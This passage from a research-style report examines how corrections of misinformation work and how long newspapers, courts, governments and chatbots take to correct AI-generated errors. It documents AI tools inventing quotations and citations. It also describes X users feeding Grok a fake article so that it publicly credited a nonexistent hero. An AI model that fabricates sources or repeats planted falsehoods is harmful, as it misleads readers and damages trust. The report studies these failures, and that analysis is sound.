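The fading matters more the longer a falsehood stays relevant. The rumour about Anna Mae's gave July 31 as the bakery's closing date, after which anyone could see that it was open, so the effect of a correction in late July had to last little more than a week. A false medical claim has no such date, and people may see it again long after the correction's effect has faded.

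### Backfire is rare among readers

Corrections generally make beliefs more accurate and rarely strengthen the beliefs they attack. Many people have worried that corrections might strengthen false beliefs, largely because Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that corrections in realistic news articles sometimes did so among readers whose politics inclined them that way. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* recounts that Wood and Porter (2019) looked for this effect on a much larger scale, with thousands of participants and dozens of polarised issues. They found that it was rare and that corrections generally moved beliefs towards the facts. Nyhan and Reifler later took much the same view in a 2020 paper with Guess, which acknowledges that people sometimes resist corrections but cites meta-analyses in which fact-checks generally made beliefs more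 accurate.

Altay and colleagues also looked into the worry that corrections make people distrust everything. They found that comments under some false posts had no significant effect on belief in the true posts or in the false posts without comments.

People can still become more entrenched for other reasons. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* reports an experiment in which a chatbot used only factual information but argued from values opposed to the participant's. Some participants became more committed to their original policy position. The chatbot was not correcting a falsehood, so this is evidence about clashing values, but it does suggest that a correction should stick to the facts in dispute.

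### Authors delete the post but keep posting

A correction can also reach the person who posted the falsehood, who has more to lose from it than other readers. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* reports a study of 264,600 posts on X from mid-2024 and early 2025, each with at least one proposed Community Note. Like Renault and colleagues, the researchers compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below the threshold for display. Authors were 32% more likely to delete a post if it had a public note. They also deleted posts sooner when the note appeared sooner, and verified users were particularly quick.

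The 32% is a relative increase, and most authors leave the post up. Renault and colleagues found a larger relative increase, about 84%, but more than four-fifths of the publicly noted posts in their study stayed online.

In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts. They compared these with posts that had a proposed note that never became visible. After a first correction, the number of original posts changed by −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%).

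To see whether the posts became more accurate, the researchers had a GPT model classify posts from the four days before the correction and the four days after it. The number of misleading posts rose by 3.8% (interval −0.7% to +8.4%). The increase could be chance, but a fall of more than 0.7% is unlikely. This result depends on how accurately the model identified misleading posts, and four days is a short time to change a habit.

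Both findings can hold because they concern different decisions. The Rochester researchers think authors delete posts mainly to protect their reputation, and deleting a post does this by removing the note too. An author can delete a post without changing their mind, and can publish something equally false the next day. Chuai, Renault and colleagues compared authors who deleted the corrected post with those who kept it, and found no significant difference in how much they posted afterwards.

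The average also hides a group that may have reacted badly. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading content before the correction published 10.2% more posts after it. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3% over four weeks, although that increase was not significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. The share of their posts that were misleading did not change detectably, so they seem to have posted more of the same. Chuai, Renault and colleagues also cite a field experiment on X in which users who were directly corrected for sharing false political news then reposted lower-quality, more partisan and more toxic material. The evidence that corrections backfire is therefore stronger for what some habitual posters do than for what ordinary readers believe.

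### Correcting something a chatbot said

Few experiments have tested corrections of false statements that people received from a chatbot. Most work on chatbots and misinformation uses the chatbot to correct false beliefs that people formed elsewhere. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) lists eight earlier studies of correction or error involving chatbots, and none measured both whether people's beliefs changed and whether they still trusted the chatbot.

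Sen and Lee recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot. After some small talk, Drew made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants later received a correction from Drew, a web page or another chatbot called Dr. Kerry. On a seven-point scale, belief in the claim fell by 2.8 points when Drew made the correction, 2.6 with the web page and 3.0 with Dr. Kerry. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but with 40 or fewer people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference.

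The source of the correction did affect trust in Drew, which averaged 5.6 out of 7 after the self-correction and about 4.8 after either outside correction. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction leaves a chatbot's credibility undamaged. But their study can't show whether self-correction reduced trust, because every group received a correction and participants rated their trust only at the end.

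A larger set of experiments deliberately produced false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model argued for it. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted each false claim. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. A repeat with the ordinary version of GPT-4o gave a similar result. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour went from 49% to 99% and then to 10%.

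This looks like the opposite of the continued influence effect, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The correction came at once, answered every false claim and reached everyone. Costello and colleagues also asked people directly about their beliefs, whereas the warehouse experiments test whether the false claim still affects how people reason about something else.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) examined reasoning in two experiments with 1,223 people. A misleading article written by AI influenced participants equally whether they believed a person or a machine wrote it. A disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading, like those on many chatbots, had no effect. A warning designed to lower trust in AI succeeded in lowering it but did not significantly reduce the article's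 influence. Debunking the article's content reduced its influence, and only debunking combined with the warning eliminated it.

The continued influence effect therefore applies to AI-generated text much as it does to human writing, and a specific rebuttal works better than a general caution. Corrections to AI-generated text probably also fade, since fading depends on the reader's memory and attention, but neither Sen and Lee nor Costello and colleagues measured belief again days later. The findings on deletion apply only to people who post a chatbot's output under their own name, because a chatbot has no reputation among followers to protect. The figures for reach apply least. Readers of a false article could have looked for a fact-check, but a private chatbot answer usually has none, and nobody notifies earlier users when the answer changes.

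Practice with an AI corrector also does not seem to prepare people for the next falsehood. Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge news items over a month and discuss the evidence with a chatbot. Their accuracy was 21% higher with its help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start. The size of the decline is uncertain because the sample is small and each unaided test had only four new items, but there was no sign that unaided accuracy had improved.

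## How long do newspapers, governments and courts take to correct AI errors they published?

Newspapers, government departments and courts have identifiable people who can correct what they publish, yet the known corrections of their AI errors took from a few hours to several months. Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of cases kept by the trade magazine Press Gazette, covers false statements, invented authors and undisclosed use of AI. Articles with invented authors or undisclosed AI use may contain no factual errors, so correction times for false statements need separate treatment.

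### An invented quotation in the New York Times

On April 14, 2026, the New York Times published an article about Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney securing a majority government. It quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, calling members of parliament who had defected to Carney's Liberals "turncoats" and telling them to resign their seats. The article attributed the words to a March speech, but Poilievre had never said them. According to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the quotation also appeared in print on page A7.

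A reader questioned the remark attributed to Poilievre within a day. Cyca (2026), in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, recounts that on April 15 someone called Iris replied to a Bluesky post by the article's reporter, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the paper's Canada bureau chief. Iris had looked through Poilievre's March speeches without finding the remark and asked where it came from.

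The Times corrected the article on May 1, 17 days after publication and 16 days after the question. It replaced the quotation with a milder passage from an April speech, in which Poilievre proposed letting constituents petition to remove a member who switches parties. In an editors' note at the bottom, reproduced by Willison (2026), the paper explained that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. The paper also acknowledged that he had not called the defectors turncoats in the speech.

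A spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like a transcript, so the reporter could have checked the words against the video before publication. The spokesperson blamed the delay on the reporter not using Bluesky regularly. This may explain why Iris's question went unanswered, but not how the paper eventually learned of the error.

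Cyca argues that most of the article's readers had seen the false version by May 1 and will probably never find out about the error. The Times has not released the readership figures needed to check this, but a rough calculation supports it. Even if the article's daily views had halved only every two days, less than 0.3% of its views would have come after the first 17 days. The online correction also could not change copies already printed.

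### From a few hours to several months

Few other cases have such complete dates. The table lists the journalism and publishing cases whose timelines are at least partly known.

| Publication and error | Published | Flagged | Corrected | Who noticed | Form of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, invented quotation | April 14, 2026 | April 15 | May 1 | A reader | Quotation replaced, editors' note |
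| Ars Technica, invented quotations | A Friday in February 2026 | Same day | Same day | Readers | Article deleted, explanation later |
| Sacramento Bee, accusers' accounts mixed up | April 2026 | Unknown | Shortly after publication | An editor, according to the owner | Line removed, no note |
| *The Future of Truth*, 26 quotations that failed checks | May 12, 2026 | May 17 | By October 6 | A New York Times reporter | New edition |
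| Journal of the Law Society of Scotland, disputed quotations | September 2025 | Unknown | October 31, 2025 | An editor in Toronto | Article removed, apology |
| CNET, errors in AI-drafted articles | From November 2022 | By January 2023 | January 2023 | Outsiders, then staff | Corrections to 41 of 77 articles |
| Peter Vandermeersch's blog, invented quotations | 2025 or earlier for two posts | Late 2025 | March 2026 | The author, later a journalist | Public admission |

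The technology site Ars Technica pulled a story containing AI-generated quotations within hours. Its reporter, Benj Edwards, was covering a blog post by Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who believed that an AI agent had published an attack on him. Edwards tried to extract quotations from the post with one AI tool, which refused because the post described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reports that readers soon noticed the quotations weren't in the post.

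Edwards asked for the article to be taken down because he was too ill to fix it. It was published and deleted on the same Friday, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. At first, anyone who followed the link found only a "page not found" message. The editor-in-chief's note explaining that the quotations were false appeared on a later day. Aftermath objects that news sites normally amend a faulty article and leave it up. An amended article would have told returning readers what was wrong much sooner.

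Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis in Ireland, knew about some of his errors for months. He used chatbots to summarise reports for a blog about journalism and then quoted from the summaries. Late in 2025 he noticed that two posts contained AI-generated quotations but did not correct them, which he later said was wrong. He admitted the problem publicly in March 2026, after NRC, a Dutch newspaper he had once edited, exposed it.

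The NRC journalist Menno van den Bos had searched for the source of each quotation and found unverifiable ones in 15 of 53 posts. One post attributed quotations from eight people to a special issue of the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), but none of the eight appeared in it. One of them describes in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) how long it took to search for a remark that turned out not to exist. Checking a false quotation can take far more work than generating one, because the checker has to rule out every place where the person might have said it.

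How long a correction takes often depends on when an outsider starts to investigate. In autumn 2025, Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local in Toronto, looked into a freelancer, Victoria Goldiee, whose pitch had seemed machine-written. Several people quoted in her earlier articles denied ever speaking to her. Four publications then removed her work. The Guardian's article was about a month old, the Scottish law journal's was one or two months old, and one at the non-profit outlet Outrider dated from 2024. Outrider's lag was much longer because its article was already older when Hune-Brown began making calls.

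A complaint about one article can lead editors to find errors in others. The technology site CNET began using an AI system to draft personal finance explainers in November 2022. After criticism of one explainer, its editors audited all 77 and corrected 41, or 53%. The editor-in-chief described only a few of the corrections as substantial. Others fixed transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague wording.

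Printed books are slower to correct. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) recounts that a New York Times reporter called him about a suspicious quotation five days after his book about AI and truth came out. Two days later, the newspaper reported that the book contained invented quotations. Rosenbaum eventually identified 26 faulty quotations and has since corrected one, attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, in a new edition. The public could read a rebuttal within a week of publication, but copies of the first edition already sold still contained the false text.

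In most of these cases, someone outside the publication found the error. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Recursive Press Freedom as the Capacity to Control and Learn from Mistakes* argues that a strong press can report on its own and others' mistakes, and that generative AI threatens this ability because so much about its use is unknown. NRC demonstrated this ability when it investigated its former editor. The New York Times illustrated the threat when it declined to tell Cyca which tool had produced the false quotation, which left other newsrooms unable to check whether they were using the same one.

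### Edits that readers can't see

A publisher can also fix an error without telling anyone. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee, a Californian newspaper owned by McClatchy, published an article about sexual assault allegations against the politician Eric Swalwell. An AI tool had produced it by rewriting the paper's own reporting for a different audience. According to *Erroneous AI* (Setty, 2026), one sentence conflated the experiences of different women who had accused Swalwell. The original reporters reviewed the article before publication but missed the mistake.

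The paper later removed the sentence without publishing a correction, which Setty considers an apparent breach of McClatchy's policy. McClatchy disputes this account. An executive told Setty that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor had changed it shortly after publication because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Readers who had attributed one woman's experience to another needed to be told, even if the sentence was merely unclear and the change was therefore ordinary editing.

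When a publisher corrects a page without saying so, even readers who return to it won't learn of the error unless they remember the old wording. The edit also leaves no public date for calculating how long the correction took.

The novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss noticed that Harper's Bazaar's Dutch edition had misdescribed the plots of his book and others in its list of the best Dutch books of 2024. He asked ChatGPT about his book and got a similar description. After he complained, the magazine took the article down, told only him that it contained factual errors, and republished a corrected version without answering his questions about AI. It admitted using AI only after the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked.

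Two Danish newspapers were more open. Politiken listed invented prizes and books in a fact box about an author, and later added a note that explained the error and mentioned AI. Berlingske deleted seven paragraphs from an article and corrected two quotations. Its journalist had asked an AI tool to summarise expert comments from an earlier article but had not supplied the article, so the tool made them up. Berlingske's editor-in-chief publicly acknowledged that the journalist had broken the paper's rules on AI.

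### Invented authors and undisclosed AI

Science magazine took about three months to discover that it had published an article by an impostor. Someone posing as the British journalist Caroline Williams had sold it a story, apparently written with AI, about how heartbeats affect the brain. The editors had dealt with the impostor only by email. They found out when they saw the real Williams warning other editors online, and they removed the article on September 16, 2026.

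In their note, they reported no specific factual errors so far, although two quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. The clearest falsehood was therefore the author's name, which took three months to correct. That time can't be compared directly with the 17 days for Poilievre's invented quotation.

An invented author can become more credible with each article that stays online. Canadian outlets published more than two dozen pieces by "Daniel Robson", apparently an AI-generated persona. The editor of the magazine Policy Options, one of those outlets, told Press Gazette that earlier bylines in other Canadian publications had made Robson seem trustworthy. Several outlets removed the articles in 2026 after they were contacted by an editor at Türkiye Today, who had received a pitch from Robson. Some of the articles had been online since 2025.

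Wired had a similar experience with a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard. It removed her article soon after publishing it in May 2025, after an unusual payment request raised suspicion. Business Insider and SFGate removed her articles only after Press Gazette began investigating her that summer.

Some publishers respond to AI use even when nobody has found a falsehood. The Australian site Crikey took down an article the day after publishing it because the author had used ChatGPT to proofread and suggest alternative phrasings. The Financial Times left up a Harvard professor's column but added a notice that AI had shortened the draft. The Wall Street Journal defended a similar use of AI by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, saying the opinion was his own. These responses depend on each outlet's rules, so Crikey's next-day removal does not show how fast newspapers correct false statements.

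### Copies outlast the original

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts in Iran used for a covert influence campaign. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators used seven fictitious authors to place almost 100 articles in online publications. The earliest dated from July 2025, so some had been online for up to 15 months.

One of the invented authors was "Ervin Hoskins", whose column about the cost of the war with Iran appeared in the Port St. Joe Star, a small weekly in Florida. Syzov's Ukrainian summary (2026) of the Washington Post's report links to the column at a web address dated September 22. The Star's publisher had received the column from PeaceVoice, a think tank that had supplied columns for years, and did not check who Hoskins was. The Star took the column down after OpenAI's report. Another Florida paper, the Apalachicola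 Times, appears to have published the same column, and Tobitt found it still online in mid-October.

The Star took at most about three weeks to make its correction, but other copies of the column were still uncorrected. Each copy has its own web address, and someone has to find and remove it.

Syndication, the sale of the same material to several publications, can spread an error to all of them at once. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer carried a summer reading list that included nonexistent books. A freelancer had made the list with AI for King Features, a syndication company, and a handful of newspapers had acquired it. The Sun-Times removed the section from its electronic edition but could not recall the printed copies.

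The original source of a false picture may correct it while copies remain. In May 2026, several British newspapers and the New York Post reported that Thai policemen had dressed in drag to catch a drug dealer. They relied on an AI-altered photograph from a Thai police station's Facebook page. The station later posted that the picture was AI-made, but the Daily Star had already put the story on its front page.

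### Government and consultancy reports

On May 22, 2025, the White House released a report on children's health by the Make America Healthy Again Commission, chaired by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the studies cited in the report did not exist. The White House replaced the file the same day, and its press secretary blamed formatting problems.

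The administration did not confirm that anyone had used AI, but The Washington Post found strong signs of it, including web addresses with a tag that ChatGPT adds to its references. The correction took seven days, and almost all of that time passed before the public learned of the error.

The consulting firm Deloitte took much longer to correct a report for Australia's employment department on an automated system for penalising welfare recipients. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent academic works, and the Australian Financial Review reported the problem in August. On October 3, the department posted a revised version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model and omitted an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte also agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000.

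The department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but readers could not verify a claim whose only support was a hallucinated citation. About half of the three-month delay came after Rudge's discovery. A consultancy and its client may need to agree on wording, responsibility and money before publishing a new version, whereas a newspaper can change a web page on its own.

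### Does an opponent make correction faster?

The losing side's lawyer has an unusually strong motive to read court documents closely. On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. On July 22, a lawyer for the company wrote to the judge that the opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and included quotations that did not appear in them. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

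On July 20, 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. Two days later, the state's lawyers pointed out that the order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Wingate replaced the order within days.

| Document | Published | Flagged | Corrected | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
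| White House health report | May 22, 2025 | May 29 | May 29 | Journalists |
| Deloitte report | July 2025 | August | October 3 | A legal scholar |
| Neals's opinion | June 30, 2025 | July 22 | July 23 | Lawyers for the losing side |
| Wingate's order | July 20, 2025 | July 22 | Within days | Lawyers for the losing side |

In the CorMedix case, the opposing side took 22 days to report the errors, and the judge acted in one day. In the New York Times case, a reader asked about the error within a day, but the correction took 16 days. Having an opponent therefore seems to help most after someone has noticed the error. The lawyer's letter went to the judge, who could withdraw the opinion, while Iris's question was a reply on a social network that the reporter seldom used.

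Wingate's order may have drawn objections sooner than Neals's opinion because it immediately stopped the state from enforcing its law, while Neals's opinion only allowed a lawsuit to continue. Lawyers have the strongest reason to check a ruling when it immediately harms their client, and little reason to report an error that helps their client.

The White House's same-day replacement shows that publicity can prompt a correction as quickly as a legal opponent can. With so few cases, the difference between courts and other institutions could also be due to chance.

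Opponents cannot catch an error if they have no chance to respond. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two non-existent court decisions. The wife challenged them on appeal, and the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order on June 30, 2025. The trial court might have caught the problem by looking up the two decisions before signing.

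Like Ars Technica, the federal judges removed the false text long before they explained it. Wingate at first referred only to clerical errors. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, about three months after the rulings, Neals reported that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate reported that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service. The explanation matters to other courts because they can't tell from a withdrawn order whether they need to change how their own staff use AI.

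### Errors that nobody found

All these cases became known because someone noticed the error and made it public. Nobody knows how many newspaper articles, reports or rulings contain AI errors, so these cases can't show what share gets corrected or how long a typical correction takes. The error rates for CNET (41 of 77) and Vandermeersch (15 of 53) come from batches that someone checked after finding a problem, so they probably overstate how often AI-assisted articles go wrong elsewhere.

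A list of scandals rarely includes errors that editors silently fix within minutes, so it may make corrections look slower than they are. It also omits errors that nobody has noticed, which makes corrections look faster.

Research on human errors in newspapers suggests that the share of errors that go unnoticed or ignored could be very large. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), Scott Maier asked sources for articles in ten American daily newspapers whether those articles were accurate. The sources identified factual errors in 1,220 articles, and the newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of those articles. Many of the errors were probably minor, and some sources may have been wrong about the facts.

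Maier measured how often corrections appear, so the study can't show whether newspapers correct AI errors faster or slower than human ones. But most of the faulty articles in the study had no correction, so the 17 days at the New York Times should not count as typical. A similar study of AI errors would have to start with a sample of published articles and check every quotation and reference in them.

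## How soon do chatbots and AI search summaries stop repeating a falsehood?

When a newspaper corrects an online article, everyone who opens it afterwards gets the new text. A chatbot writes a separate answer to each question, so one person may get the old error a minute after another got the right answer. False answers therefore rarely stop all at once, and researchers can only compare how often they appear before and after an event such as the publication of a fact-check. How quickly they become rare depends mostly on which part of the product contains the error.

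### Five places where an error can be

If the error is in the model's weights, there is no separate entry to correct, so the company has to train the model further or replace it. Users keep getting the error until the new version is out. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) studies ways to make a model forget a particular claim. In its example, OLMO-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, confidently answered a scientific question without properly accounting for what had happened to the research after it was published.

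A chatbot that takes an error from a web page stops repeating it when the page's owner corrects it or when the search system finds a better page. For recent news, the main difficulty is finding the right page. In February 2026, Suzgun and Zou put 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories to six chatbots (*Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI*, Stanford HAI, 2026). Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% occurred because the chatbot found no relevant page and 32.7% because it used a different page on the same broad topic. When a chatbot retrieved the right page, its answer was almost always correct.

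This also means a correction has no effect on a chatbot that can't read it. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site. Two of the six chatbots never cited the BBC and a third cited it in 0.2% of answers, although every question came from a BBC story. A correction published only on a site with such restrictions might never influence these chatbots.

An operator may also store an answer and reuse it when someone else asks the same question, to save computing. A stored answer can stay wrong after its source is corrected, until it expires or the operator deletes it.

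Operators also give the model hidden instructions, for example to avoid certain topics, and many add filters that block some questions or answers. They can edit both without changing the model. Finally, the error may be in the conversation itself, because a user has pasted in a false article. Starting a new conversation removes it.

| Where the error is | What repairs it | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
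| Weights | Further training or a new model | Weeks to months |
| Retrieved page | A corrected page, or a better one that the system finds first | Minutes to weeks |
| Stored answer | Deletion or expiry | Seconds to days |
| Instructions or filter | The operator edits them | Minutes to hours |
| Conversation | The user starts a new one | Immediate |

These times are estimates because companies seldom publish their own figures. Outsiders usually can't tell which part of a system contains an error, and a company may hide an error in one part by changing another. For example, a filter can suppress a false answer that the model's weights would still produce.

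### An operator can change answers within hours

The US government's new chatbot is an unusually public example of how quickly answers can change. President Donald Trump launched America.gov, which draws its answers from official federal sources, on September 29, 2026. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, the chatbot answered that federal sources showed no fraud large enough to change the result. According to *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), the answers started changing while Trump was still speaking at the launch, although news reports described an overnight change. The chatbot then replied to the same question that the site couldn't answer "political questions".

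*Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) describes a chatbot that changed how it responded twice in one day. On Tuesday morning, when Legum asked about Trump's claim that grocery prices had come way down, it cited official data showing that they had not fallen sharply. It refused to answer in the afternoon, but by the evening it was answering questions of this kind again.

Accounts of the chatbot's answers the next day differ. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report, found that the chatbot refused to discuss fraud in 2020 but still rejected the claim that the United States had its "worst inflation ever" under Joe Biden. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) says that it also refused to answer CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale about inflation. Dale asked about a slightly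 different claim, that Trump inherited the worst inflation in history, and may have asked at a different hour, so both accounts can be right.

The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. Nobody outside the White House has confirmed what changed, but whole topics disappeared and came back within a day, which suggests a change to instructions or filters, because retraining a model would have taken longer.

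Refusals replaced accurate answers in this episode, so it wasn't a correction. But it shows that an operator can stop a product from giving a particular answer within hours if a refusal is acceptable instead, so it is hard to blame the technology when a company leaves a known falsehood in its answers for weeks.

Microsoft seems to have dealt with some false answers by removing the AI summaries. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In mid-July, they put the questions to six chatbots and to search engines. Microsoft Bing's AI summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them.

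Google told NPR that it had already updated some of its answers. NPR published its report on August 30, so these changes took at most about six weeks from the test. Withdrawing a summary removes the falsehood without correcting it, so readers must work out the answer from the ordinary search results.

### Fixing one question may leave others wrong

If Microsoft blocked only the questions NPR had sent, someone who worded the question differently might still get the false summary. Small changes to a question can affect whether a model answers correctly. In their study, Suzgun and Zou changed one detail in some of the questions, such as who had made a statement. Four leading models answered between 88% and 96% of the ordinary questions correctly, but their scores on the altered questions ranged from 70% for xAI's Grok 4 down to 19% for GPT-5.

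A chatbot could flag a false detail and still answer the question incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the altered details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% but had the highest score because its searches often turned up the real facts. A company that trains a model to challenge false assumptions may therefore also need to improve its search.

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots in which the same prompt gave different results. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a company has fixed the error. A proper check would involve asking several versions of the question, several times each.

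### What happened after Full Fact published its fact-checks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has measured more directly whether a published correction changes chatbots' answers. Starting in February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question for each fact-check that a reader might plausibly ask. They put the question to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Google's Gemini shortly before publishing the fact-check and again afterwards.

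Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by AI models in five months, 33 of them made before a fact-check appeared and six after. A single entry in its published list can cover several models. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 earlier entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash in eleven, Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so these counts can't be turned into error rates.

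The table shows the cases for which Full Fact describes what happened next.

| Subject of the question | Wrong before the fact-check | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fake picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three right |
| Green Party campaign video taken for a victory party | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both right |
| Lease notice taken as evidence of early plans for "Number 10 North" | Grok | Right |
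| AI image of burning charity ambulances | Grok | Right, citing Full Fact |
| Katie Hopkins confronting Muslim MPs in parliament | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Right, citing Full Fact |
| AI image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | Grok right, both Gemini models still wrong |
| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok still wrong |
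| AI video of a cost-of-living protest | Grok | Still wrong |
| Real footage of a 2020 market fire, called AI-generated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Still wrong |
| Footage of a 2025 march, dated to 2026 | ChatGPT and all three Gemini models | Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrong |
| Remark attributed to Zohran Mamdani | Grok | Fixed, with a new error |

The last case began with a rumour that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had banned Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the United Kingdom. Grok correctly rejected the rumour but falsely added that Mamdani had said the country had "lost its moral compass". After the fact-check appeared, Grok dropped the invented remark but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Because a model writes the whole answer again, it can fix one sentence and introduce a mistake in another.

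At least one model still repeated an old error for five of the 33 entries. Full Fact describes clear improvements for only seven subjects, one of which (the picture of Earth) is also among the five. It reports neither a surviving error nor a clear improvement for the remaining 22, so these can't be counted as corrected.

The answers improved days after the wrong ones appeared, though Full Fact gives no exact intervals. Some improvements could be chance, given how much answers vary, but that is unlikely where the new answer cited Full Fact's own article. In those cases the chatbot relied on a finished fact-check, so the delay before its correction included the time needed to write one.

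Both companies that replied to Full Fact objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that the charity had used an application programming interface (API), which gives software developers access to a model, rather than the ordinary ChatGPT app. It added that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the pictures or videos themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that few people use AI through an API. When Google put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them.

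The objection about the channel is a good one, because an app has its own instructions and search tools, and its users may have seen fewer errors than Full Fact did. The objection about links could matter for most of the 33 entries, which concern pictures or videos, since a model that can't open a post has to answer without seeing them. But six entries concern written claims, such as the remark attributed to Mamdani, and the lack of an image file can't explain those.

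Google's other points are weaker. Two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was from what Full Fact called the most recent one, and it made two of the five errors that remained. Google also ran its own check only after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online. That suggests the website was right by then, but doesn't show that it was right while the false claims were spreading. The trial is a poor guide to how often ordinary users get wrong answers, but it is better evidence that a fact-check can change an answer within days and sometimes doesn't.

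### Grok and the false hero of Bondi Beach

Full Fact's trial began with falsehoods that were already circulating. After the attack on Bondi Beach in Sydney, a chatbot helped to spread a falsehood from the first night. On Sunday, December 14, 2025, two gunmen opened fire on a Hanukkah event, killing 15 people. Ahmed Al Ahmed, a 43-year-old tobacconist, wrestled a weapon from one of them. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, reconstructed Grok's statements about him to X users.

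Someone registered a website called The Daily on the day of the attack. The site, which seemed to be AI-generated, had an article that credited Ahmed's actions to "Edward Crabtree", who does not exist. Almost nothing else on the site worked except an apparently false story about a climate summit.

Early on Monday morning, two X users who objected to a post praising Ahmed began questioning Grok. It first gave the correct name, but after one of them supplied the text of the false article, it replied publicly that Crabtree had disarmed the gunman and was in line for a medal. Other accounts tried the same trick with varying success. Grok also named Crabtree in replies to people who had not asked about him, including a confused user who wanted to know who the hero was and someone with questions about a children's book.

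Users corrected Grok repeatedly, and its answers gradually improved. While Ahmed was still in hospital, Information Age asked Grok who had tackled the gunman. Grok named Ahmed and traced the false name to The Daily, although other replies still occasionally credited Crabtree. The magazine asked xAI how this had happened and received what looked like an automatic response, "Legacy Media Lies".

The attack was too recent to be in Grok's weights, so xAI did not need to retrain the model. The error started in one conversation and then appeared in others, probably because Grok's searches were finding the article or posts that repeated it. Blocking one newly registered site would have removed the original source, but not the copies in users' posts. The correction lag has no clear end because Grok was giving right and wrong answers during the same period. Grok's replies on X are separate public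 posts, so a later correct reply does not remove an earlier false one.

### Ashley MacIsaac's dispute with Google

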